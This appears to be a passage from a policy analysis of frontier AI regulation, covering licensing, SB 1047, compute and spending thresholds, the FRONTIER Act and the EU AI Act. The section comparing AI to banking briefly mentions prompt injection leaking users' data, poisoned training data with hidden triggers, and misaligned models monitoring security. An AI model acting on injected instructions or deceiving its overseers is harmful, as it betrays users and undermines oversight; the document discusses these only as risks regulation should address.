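Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, nevertheless think that licensing would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an academic who needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. The trial court treated the program's source code as speech. On Mark and Scher's reading, the appeal court did not extend this to object code, the version a machine runs. They argue that a model's weights resemble object code, since nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. Engineers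 do write, read and discuss training algorithms, so the First Amendment probably protects those.

*Bernstein* is not binding, and critics can reply that a language model's whole function is to produce expression. Mark and Scher accept that the text people create with a model is probably protected, but they still expect courts to allow licensing with procedural safeguards. Courts seem more likely to allow a licence that depends on whether a model can help build a weapon than one that depends on the political opinions in its output.

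Licensing also needs a clear basis in statute. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The executive branch has already limited access to some models without a new law. An executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which removed them from public access. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until officials approved a wider release.

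The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argues that these steps together amount to licensing, and fears that an administration could secretly favour allies or demand changes to a model's outputs. Four members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department to state its legal authority and criteria, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office.

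The Center for American Progress does want Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and court review. A statute would answer the objection about authority but might take effect too late for the models that prompted it. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would begin only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

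## California's SB 1047 and the choice of which models to cover

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have placed several of these duties on developers: a published safety plan, a duty of reasonable care and yearly outside audits. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The governor vetoed the bill that September, and Wiener called the decision a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*. Much of the dispute was about which models such a law should cover, which the drafters of every later law on developers have also had to decide.

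### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained using more than 10^26 operations, if that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Lower thresholds applied to companies that fine-tuned a covered model.

Before training the model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for severe risks and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The developer then had to publish a redacted copy. The shutdown duty applied only to training and to copies under the developer's control, so according to a California Assembly analysis, the models that open-source users downloaded would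 not contain "an immutable kill switch".

More duties applied before the developer released the model or put it to work internally. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. It had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The bill defined critical harms as:

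- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could readily find elsewhere. This exclusion applied the idea of marginal risk to a model's outputs.

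The state's attorney general could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also seek a penalty based on the cost of the computing used in training. The maximum was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $20 million and $60 million for a model trained with $200 million of computing.

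Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Guide to SB 1047* that reasonable care is the default standard in common law and does not require preventing all harm. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. Developers could read their rivals' published protocols, which partly answers the worry that a jury might later condemn precautions that had seemed sensible. But a company that matched its rivals could still lose in court, because the comparison was not conclusive.

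### The governor's two objections

In the veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences. Newsom objected mainly to the bill's choice of which models to cover.

One objection to the bill was that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones or more so, and that a law on large models could give the public "a false sense of security". According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, most supporters regarded the compute threshold of 10^26 as a rough proxy, meant to cover the generation of models after GPT-4 and Claude 3. The bill required a state agency to update the threshold every year, starting by 2027.

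The updates would have helped less than they seem to, because the agency could not change the $100 million condition. If a cheap model trained on genetic data had turned out to be dangerous, the agency could not have covered it by lowering the compute threshold. Newsom was therefore right that the bill had a gap, although it did protect employees of a covered developer who reported a critical risk from any of its models, whatever the size. But a gap is normally a reason to add a rule for dangerous small models, not to leave the large ones uncovered. It supports a veto only if the public would have become complacent, and Newsom gave no evidence of that in his message.

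Newsom also objected that the bill ignored where and how a system is used, which is in brief the case for regulating uses. He said the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

Supporters can answer this objection from the bill's text. The duties concerned critical harms, and the developer owed them for the model as a whole, regardless of how many basic functions its customers built. A firm that used the model to summarise meetings had no duties under the bill. Critical harms also don't depend on a sensitive setting, since someone who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen may be at home. The bill left all other law in force, so California remained free to regulate hiring or lending separately. Newsom said he had signed over a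 dozen bills on specific, known risks in the previous 30 days. The objection is therefore weak against a bill limited to mass casualties and damage on this scale, though it would be strong against a law meant to govern AI in general.

### Why legislators chose training compute

Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who held workshops on how to define frontier AI, described the advantages of using a training compute threshold. For a given type of model, more compute strongly correlates with greater capability, so new capabilities are likely to appear first in the models that use the most. Compute is also fairly easy to define, measure and verify. Because training the largest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, a high threshold would automatically exempt small developers. Staff of Microsoft and OpenAI gave the workshops technical advice, and Toner was then an unpaid member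 of OpenAI's board, so companies that such a law would cover had some part in the discussion.

Compute also helps regulators anticipate new models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points to scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's errors decline as developers add data and compute. Before a model was trained, a regulator could use these formulas to roughly estimate what it would be able to do. The regulator could also track scarce chips and energy to find out who was planning a large training run. SB 1047 needed a measure that was available in advance because its first duties applied before training began.

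Legislators added the $100 million condition later, to stop cheaper computing from bringing ordinary models under the law. Suppose, with invented prices, that 10^26 operations cost $100 million in one year and $50 million two years later. At the later price, a developer could use almost 2 × 10^26 operations without coming under the law. The condition would have kept the law aimed at expensive projects, but a model as capable and dangerous as one covered two years earlier could have escaped it.

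### What reasoning models changed

Training compute was a good proxy as long as developers improved their models mainly by enlarging pre-training. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released its o1 models, which it had trained to reason through a problem before answering by using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the smaller version, o1-mini, a particular problem for compute thresholds. It could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and in coding, which matters for cyberattacks, but SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

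Reinforcement learning makes training compute a weaker proxy for a model's ability because it can improve a model with far less compute than pre-training needs. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, the standard view was that pre-training used about 99% of a model's training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025, industry observers estimated that later training used 10% to 20% and expected that share to grow. Two models with the same total compute could therefore differ widely in ability, depending on how their developers divided it between pre-training and later training.

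Reasoning models also perform better when they get more computing at the time of use, known as inference compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference compute often helps as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb, in which each tenfold increase in inference counts as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. Take a model trained with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's figure, and give it 10,000 times the usual computing for each task. Since 10,000 is 10^4, the exponent of the equivalent training compute is

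24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8

or about 6 × 10^26 operations. The model would perform roughly like one trained with six times the threshold. The result is very sensitive to the estimate, however. At the low end of the range the equivalent is exactly 10^26, and at the high end it is 10^28. Ord adds that many techniques stop helping well before such large increases, and that the gains are greatest on tasks where someone can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. But developers were quickly pushing those limits back, and OpenAI had already shown o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini.

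Lawmakers could respond by counting inference compute too. Ord objects that whether a model crosses the threshold would then depend partly on how people use it. A customer might push a model over the threshold by paying for longer reasoning, so the developer could not know at release whether the rule applied. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that several organisations may run the same AI agent without knowing about one another, in which case none of them could calculate the total compute.

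Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. The developer could apply this test before release, but somebody would have to decide which models had received such training. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026) compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging approach, and found that none attached any obligation to inference. Ansari still considers training compute useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

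### One model, two totals

Even if inference is excluded, the total depends on whether the law counts restarted runs and synthetic data (training material that another model generates). SB 1047 did not settle this. The table uses invented figures to show how two counting rules would treat one model.

| Computing | Operations | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training that produced the final model | 7.0 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
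| Reinforcement learning and other later training | 1.2 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Pre-training lost to failures and repeated | 0.8 × 10^25 | Does not count | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.5 × 10^25 | Does not count | Counts |
| **Total** | | **8.2 × 10^25** | **1.05 × 10^26** |

The narrow rule counts only operations that shaped the finished parameters. It is defensible because work that was lost left nothing in the model, so it cannot have made the model more dangerous. The broad rule counts all the computing the developer used to produce the model. Its supporters can argue that synthetic data can pass on the abilities of the model that generated it, and that developers could otherwise avoid the law by moving computing from training into data generation.

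Under the narrow rule, the model's computing total is 18% below 10^26 and the developer has no duties. Under the broad rule, the total is 5% above 10^26, and if the model also meets the cost condition, every duty in the bill applies. Small choices can change whether the model is covered. For example, if the developer used the same synthetic data for three models and assigned a third of the computing for that data to each, the broad total would fall to 9.5 × 10^25.

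A regulator could settle these questions by publishing a definition. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that states would publish different definitions, so a model covered in one state would be exempt in another. Toner and Fist expect developers to account creatively for their compute. As a comparison, they cite the US rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones.

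Problems with counting matter little for a model at ten times the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most powerful models to pass any threshold set today within a few years, which makes counting less of a problem for those models. But older and weaker models will pass it too, and a regulator with few experts may spend its time on them.

### Four kinds of threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested after the veto, compares four kinds of threshold:

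| What the threshold measures | Example | When the developer can know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | At any time | Small companies can build powerful models |
| The cost of development | Training compute | Before training | A weak guide to risk |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | After training | Little agreement on which tests to trust |
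| The impact | Number of commercial users | After release | The developer may not know, especially with open-weight models |

The report recommends starting with the measure that best fits the law's purpose. US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, as measured by laboratory tests, regardless of the manufacturer's size or the toy's cost. By the same logic, a law against the misuse of dangerous capabilities should rely on tests for those capabilities. But evaluators have no standard comparable to the lead tests for measuring how much a model helps someone build a weapon.

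Common measures of company size are not well suited to deciding which models to cover. The report cites DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model, and says a headcount rule could also cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. It does not rule out company measures designed for the AI industry, such as research spending.

A threshold also works better if outsiders can check who has crossed it. The report cites an earlier New York AI policy that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered. Widespread "null compliance" followed, in which outsiders could not tell whether a company that published nothing was breaking the law or was exempt. Training compute is easier to check because data centre owners can see large jobs. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing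 power to train a covered model and ask whether they planned to train one. This check would have been of little use for developers that trained models in their own data centres.

The report concludes that legislators should not rely on training compute alone, and that compute may work best as an easy first filter for finding developers who need closer scrutiny. It also recommends that regulators be able to replace the measure as well as adjust the threshold. SB 1047 would have let them adjust only the threshold.

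### Triggers based on dangerous capabilities

A law could instead apply to any model that can do something dangerous, however much computing went into it. This would address Newsom's point about small models. An earlier version of SB 1047 included part of the idea. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis describes a "hazardous capability" as one that could enable harm, such as through a mass-casualty weapon, that would be significantly harder to cause without the model. A developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could reasonably rule out any such capability, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. But both terms applied only to models that the bill already covered, and neither is in the final text.

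The disadvantage of using a capability to trigger regulation is that it appears late. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. Researchers also disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. One of the main purposes of regulating frontier developers is to discover such properties, and a law that applies only after someone has demonstrated the danger cannot make anyone look for it.

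A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 shows how broad such a trigger can be. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, proposes to ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any "precursor" trait, defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, reports that the bill lists six such traits. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

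When they announced the bill, the sponsors said that today's models can already do both things. Reason concludes from this that the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies are building now. That is a serious defect in a law meant to single out future dangers, though it may matter less to the sponsors, who also want to pause advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place.

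The bill also gives no measure of what it means to "greatly accelerate" research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research, according to Reason. A developer would have to guess whether a doubling was enough, and an individual who violated the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Rules for counting compute are also open to dispute, but once a regulator has chosen one, a developer can calculate a model's compute.

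Capability triggers may also discourage testing. If a law applies only when tests reveal a dangerous ability, a developer that suspects its model can break into computer networks has a reason to skip the test or run an easy version. Outsiders would then face the New York problem again, since they could not tell a harmless model from an untested one. According to Reason, the Sanders and Casar bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This would reduce the temptation, because deliberately avoiding an obvious test might count as reckless, but a prosecutor would have to prove what the company suspected.

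Government testing would address the problem more directly, and Sanders and Casar want their proposed agency to monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage. The agency could not test every model, so it would need a way to choose which ones to test without relying on test results. It could use training compute for this, even if compute predicts danger poorly. SB 1047 took a similar approach, in which compute and cost determined which developers had to run tests, and the remaining risk determined whether they could release the model. The gap Newsom pointed out would have remained, because nobody had to test a model that was cheap to train.

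## The case for regulating the company

A regulator can choose which companies to examine before choosing which models. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose this in a July 2025 paper, written before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They would apply a frontier AI law to companies based on their research spending, and then regulate each company's conduct as a whole. They estimate that five to ten firms in the United States develop frontier AI.

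Rules on uses cover far more organisations. In early 2025 Texas legislators considered HB 1709, a bill requiring impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or similar opportunities. Because the bill also covered small choices leading up to a decision, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a vacancy on social media, where an algorithm determines who sees it. Their example is a small business, which by their own account the bill exempted, but the argument still works for larger employers.

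### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute. It defines the relevant research as work on advanced models, trained on large and varied data, that are meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a typical person. The law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current one. A carmaker that spends $2 billion on self-driving software would probably not qualify, since the software has a narrow purpose. The $1 billion threshold is illustrative, and a legislature could count only spending on computing.

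Including planned spending in the test brings new companies under the law sooner. If investors start a laboratory in January with a budget of $2 billion, the law applies at once, probably before the first large training run. A test based only on last year's accounts would not cover the laboratory until the following January.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do. Legislators without a technical background can also understand a company's budget more easily than its training methods.

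Spending can be hard to count, however. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on data centres that both train models and serve customers. If it attributes 30% of the cost to research, the total is $900 million and the law does not apply, but at 35% the total is $1.05 billion and the company is covered. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill introduced in July, settles part of this problem by counting AI development costs whether a company records them as immediate expenses or spreads them over several years. Someone must still decide how much of the cost of a shared data centre is "attributable" to development. As with compute, such disputes matter mainly near the threshold.

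### What a rule on the company can cover

A company-wide duty can require a developer to assess the risks of its models in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that two models could together pose a serious risk that neither poses alone. For example, one might be a powerful agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and the other a much weaker model that has it. A developer can also divide a task among hundreds of small models, none of which used enough training compute to cross a threshold.

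Other dangers do not come from a model's properties. A foreign government might steal a research secret, such as a more efficient training method, and use it to build powerful models of its own. An employee the company failed to vet might sabotage its safety systems. Managers might quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent both. The risk from a company's internal use of models also depends partly on the staff and other systems involved.

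Most of these advantages come from the company-wide duties, though, and a law with a model-based trigger can impose those too. SB 53 does so by protecting whistleblowers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, and say that combining a model-based trigger with company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step. The spending trigger itself adds less. It covers a company whose models all stay below the compute threshold, and it avoids the problems of counting compute.

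A trigger based on the company also does not guarantee broad duties. The FRONTIER Act uses company spending to decide who must publish a safety framework, but its list of what the framework must contain includes the security of model weights and omits the security of research secrets.

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be. At a minimum, companies might have to disclose their riskiest activities. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, or independent auditors for especially risky decisions. The strictest version they describe resembles the regulation of nuclear power plants, with operating licences and continuous inspection.

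### When a changed model becomes a new one

Suppose a developer releases a model in March, fine-tunes it in April, connects it to a web browser in May and combines it with a second model in June. If the law requires a safety report for every new model, someone has to decide which of these steps created a new model. Counting every small change would create too much paperwork for the company, but counting only models trained from scratch could miss the change that made the model dangerous.

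Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals instead. In each report, the company would state whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or running, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to make its AI substantially more capable or to create a substantial marginal risk of severe harm, whether or not it called the result a new model. Every public model would also need an up-to-date model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave, but one spec could cover several or all of the company's models.

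They conclude that the boundary between one model and the next would then have no legal significance. That is true for the regular reports, but the extra disclosures still require someone to judge which decisions are major, which could be just as contentious. A wrong judgment would do less damage, though, because a company that dismissed the June change as minor would still have to describe any dangerous result in its next regular report.

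The FRONTIER Act has the same problem. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, which covers the July version, every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it deployed a "new or substantially modified" model. A new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write criteria for substantial modification. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group ARI's blueprint for a federal law, is closer to regular reporting. Developers would tell the government every quarter how far they had automated their own AI research, and report any material change within four business days.

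### Banks and drugs

The main precedent for regulating the company is finance, where many rules depend on characteristics of the firm, such as its size. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that this is because a bank provides its services continuously, so a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. US law regulates drugs, by contrast, largely one product at a time. Developing a drug is slow, and the manufacturer can rarely make it more dangerous once it has left the factory.

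Supporters of regulating the company compare frontier AI to banking. Users keep finding ways around a model's safeguards, and a web page can contain hidden instructions that make an AI agent reveal its user's private data. Someone may also have planted material in the training data that makes the model malfunction when it later receives a signal. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on one system, such attacks could do great harm even if the model could not help anyone build a weapon. Faults can also spread within the company, for example if it uses a misaligned model to train the next one or to monitor the company's security.

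The comparison works well for models that developers keep on their own servers. An open-weight model is more like the drug, because its developer cannot correct copies already downloaded. But unlike a drug, it can become more dangerous after release if someone else modifies it. US regulators inspect drug factories as well as approving drugs, so the contrast between the two industries is less sharp than it seems. A legislature could likewise require both supervision of AI companies and approval of particular models.

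ARI describes how AI developers might be supervised in the way banks are. A permanent team, like the one the Federal Reserve uses for the largest banks, would examine each developer's safety practices, while other officials tested its models. Officials could find different failures this way, since testing might reveal that a company did nothing after its model crossed a danger threshold, while an examination might reveal that it never ran the test.

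Bank examiners can compare a bank's capital with a required minimum, but no comparable number shows whether an AI company is safe. AI examiners would have to rely more on their own judgement, so this approach requires a government that can hire people with the necessary expertise.

### Splitting the company

A developer might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already deal with this. In some cases courts can hold a company's owners responsible for its obligations, or pool the assets of related companies in a bankruptcy. Labour law can treat closely linked companies as a single employer, and banking law has tests for who controls whom. They add that evasion would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier.

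The reply is convincing about sham subsidiaries. If a developer spends $400 million through each of three subsidiaries, a statute can treat the spending as a single $1.2 billion total. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates' spending with the developer's own, but its definition of an affiliate refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this might exclude a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. Congress could easily fix the wording, and a court might well read it more broadly.

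Genuine partnerships are harder to cover. Suppose a laboratory spends $700 million on a project and a cloud company with a minority stake in the laboratory spends another $600 million. The project costs $1.3 billion, but neither company controls the other and neither reaches $1 billion alone, so a test based on control would miss them. In their conclusion, Ball and Ramakrishnan refer to related entities "acting in concert", and a rule built on that idea could cover the project. Regulators would then have to distinguish partners from ordinary suppliers, which is harder than identifying subsidiaries.

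### Dangerous models behind the frontier

The law might also cover too few companies. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, a rule for the biggest spenders would not apply to many of the developers of those models. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks, because their models would be the first to show new forms of deception or independent action. Society would therefore need to investigate those companies anyway.

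This shows only that a rule on companies would remain useful, and they do not claim that it would be enough. They admit they have no "very good answer" for the other developers. If only a few firms behind the frontier built the dangerous systems, a second set of company rules might cover those firms, but they doubt that the number would stay small for long. Limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are most confident about making critical infrastructure more resilient, partly by using frontier models for defence, a position close to Kapoor and Narayanan's.

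The gap matters sooner if a company can catch up cheaply by building on someone else's work. One method is to modify an open-weight model. Another is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose a company with a yearly budget of $40 million does both:

- It downloads a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^24.
- It trains a smaller model with 2 × 10^25 operations, using answers from a frontier model.

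The company would need to spend 25 times as much to reach Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold, even if both models matched the frontier. ARI's blueprint would also exclude the company, because it covers only companies with both a model of at least 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs over the past year.

The FRONTIER Act treats the two models differently. It counts the original training run together with later modifications, so the fine-tuned model has a total of 3.01 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model. The company has duties only if fine-tuning someone else's model counts as having "trained" a frontier model, which the definition leaves open. The distilled model's total is only a fifth of the threshold because it excludes the computing that produced the stronger model, so the law would not cover the distilled model however capable it was.

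A rule on frontier developers could still make distillation harder, unless the stronger model's weights are public. The smaller company needs a great many answers from that model, and the law could require the model's developer to watch for customers who collect that many.

Regulators could also lower a threshold as dangerous models became cheaper to build. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. That would protect small companies from a regulator that wants to expand its reach, but only Congress could respond if a cheap model turned out to be dangerous. ARI would have the regulator adjust the compute threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by what they can do.

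### How US laws combine triggers

None of the main US laws and bills on frontier developers relies on spending alone. ARI counts three states that have enacted statutes on safety frameworks. Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the state laws the FRONTIER Act is meant to displace. The Washington Examiner reported that Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026.

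Six House members circulated a draft bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), in June 2026. Its $500 million revenue threshold applies to the previous calendar year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The figures in the table are from the July bill.

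| Law or bill | Trigger | Who has duties | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers | Large developers publish a framework for catastrophic risks | Enacted in September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | As amended, more than 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
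| Illinois SB 315 | Development of frontier models | Frontier developers | Publish a safety framework | Enacted in 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Frontier development and $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties based on AI spending and revenue | Frontier developers, in three tiers | Reports for all; frameworks and audits for large developers; continuing outside assessment for the largest | In committee; update announced in November 2026 |
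| Senate draft | Most advanced capabilities | Developers of those models | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no published text |

The House members moved closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea between June and July. The June draft measured a company's size by revenue, while the FRONTIER Act relies mainly on AI spending. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion over the past three years and taken in more than $50 million. A "very large" one has spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, defended the link to research spending as a way to avoid burdening smaller innovators. The lower spending threshold is easier to reach than Ball and Ramakrishnan's, since a company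 that spends $400 million a year would pass it within three years without spending $1 billion in any single year.

Two hypothetical companies, each with one model trained using more than 10^26 operations, illustrate the effect of the change. A retailer with $20 billion in yearly revenue has spent $600 million on AI over three years. A laboratory has spent $3 billion over the same period but earns only $20 million a year from services. California requires a framework from the retailer but not the laboratory. The FRONTIER Act requires one from the laboratory but not the retailer, because the retailer has spent too little on AI to be covered and the laboratory's three-year revenue of $60 million is just above the minimum.

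The FRONTIER Act's result makes more sense for a law about frontier research, since the retailer's size comes mostly from selling other things. But the revenue minimum is hard to justify on safety grounds. A laboratory funded entirely by investors could spend $10 billion without becoming a "large" developer, although it would still have to publish reports on the models it deployed. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover the laboratory in full.

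The Senate draft would instead apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, according to a Reuters report cited by Stan. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies that have such models. This criterion could in principle cover a cheap but powerful distilled model. But other companies cannot know how capable their models must be for the duties to apply until the negotiators publish a text.

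The choice of federal trigger could also determine which state duties survive. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. If this displaced SB 53, the retailer would no longer have to publish a framework in California, and federal law would not require one either. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act, a rival House proposal, as "a floor – not a ceiling", which would leave California free to keep stricter rules for companies such as the retailer.

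## How the EU AI Act joins model duties to high-risk uses

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act put duties on developers. The EU's AI Act also puts duties on the software firm and the employer in the recruitment example. It is the fullest attempt so far to write into law the view that legislators can regulate both models and uses by making each company in the supply chain responsible for what it knows and controls.

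European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the Act's timetable, explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Council and the Parliament added the chapter on models during the negotiations. A company can be subject to both sets of rules. OpenAI, for instance, is the provider of both its models and the ChatGPT system.

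### Duties at four points in the chain

| Who has duties | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | As a rule, more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, respect copyright, publish a summary of the training data |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | All of the above, and also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against attack |
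| Provider of a high-risk system | A listed use, or a safety role in a regulated product | Manage risks, check data, document the system, allow for human oversight, assess compliance before sale |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Using such a system at work | Follow the instructions, supervise and monitor the system, tell the people it affects |

The 10^23 FLOP threshold comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which are not legally binding. It applies to models that can generate text, speech, images or video. Because it is a thousandth of California's threshold, the Act covers many models well below the frontier. Their providers have fairly light duties, and providers of open-source models are exempt from some of them. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a model provider, normally if the modification uses more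 than a third of the compute used to train the original.

A model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but may argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable, which narrows the gap that Newsom saw in SB 1047. But the Commission would first have to notice the small, dangerous model, and the developer has no duty to look for systemic risks until the model is designated.

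The Act classifies systems as high-risk by their use, not by compute. A system is high-risk if it is a product such as a medical device, or a safety part of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example. Before selling a listed system, the provider must check and document that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. At present only some biometric systems on the list need an outside assessor, so the maker of a recruitment tool assesses its own product.

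### How a customer becomes a provider

Companies do not always stay in the role they started in. A bank or retailer may rework a product so thoroughly that the firm that sold it no longer knows what it does. Article 25 connects the layers by making whoever causes certain changes the provider of the resulting high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives three ways in which a company can take on this role:

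- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may leave the duties with the original provider.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee or plan for it in the conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose the provider assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for a think tank series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported, describes a hypothetical retailer with a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department then uses the tool to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance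 records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. The retailer has probably become a provider unless the vendor had anticipated all these changes.

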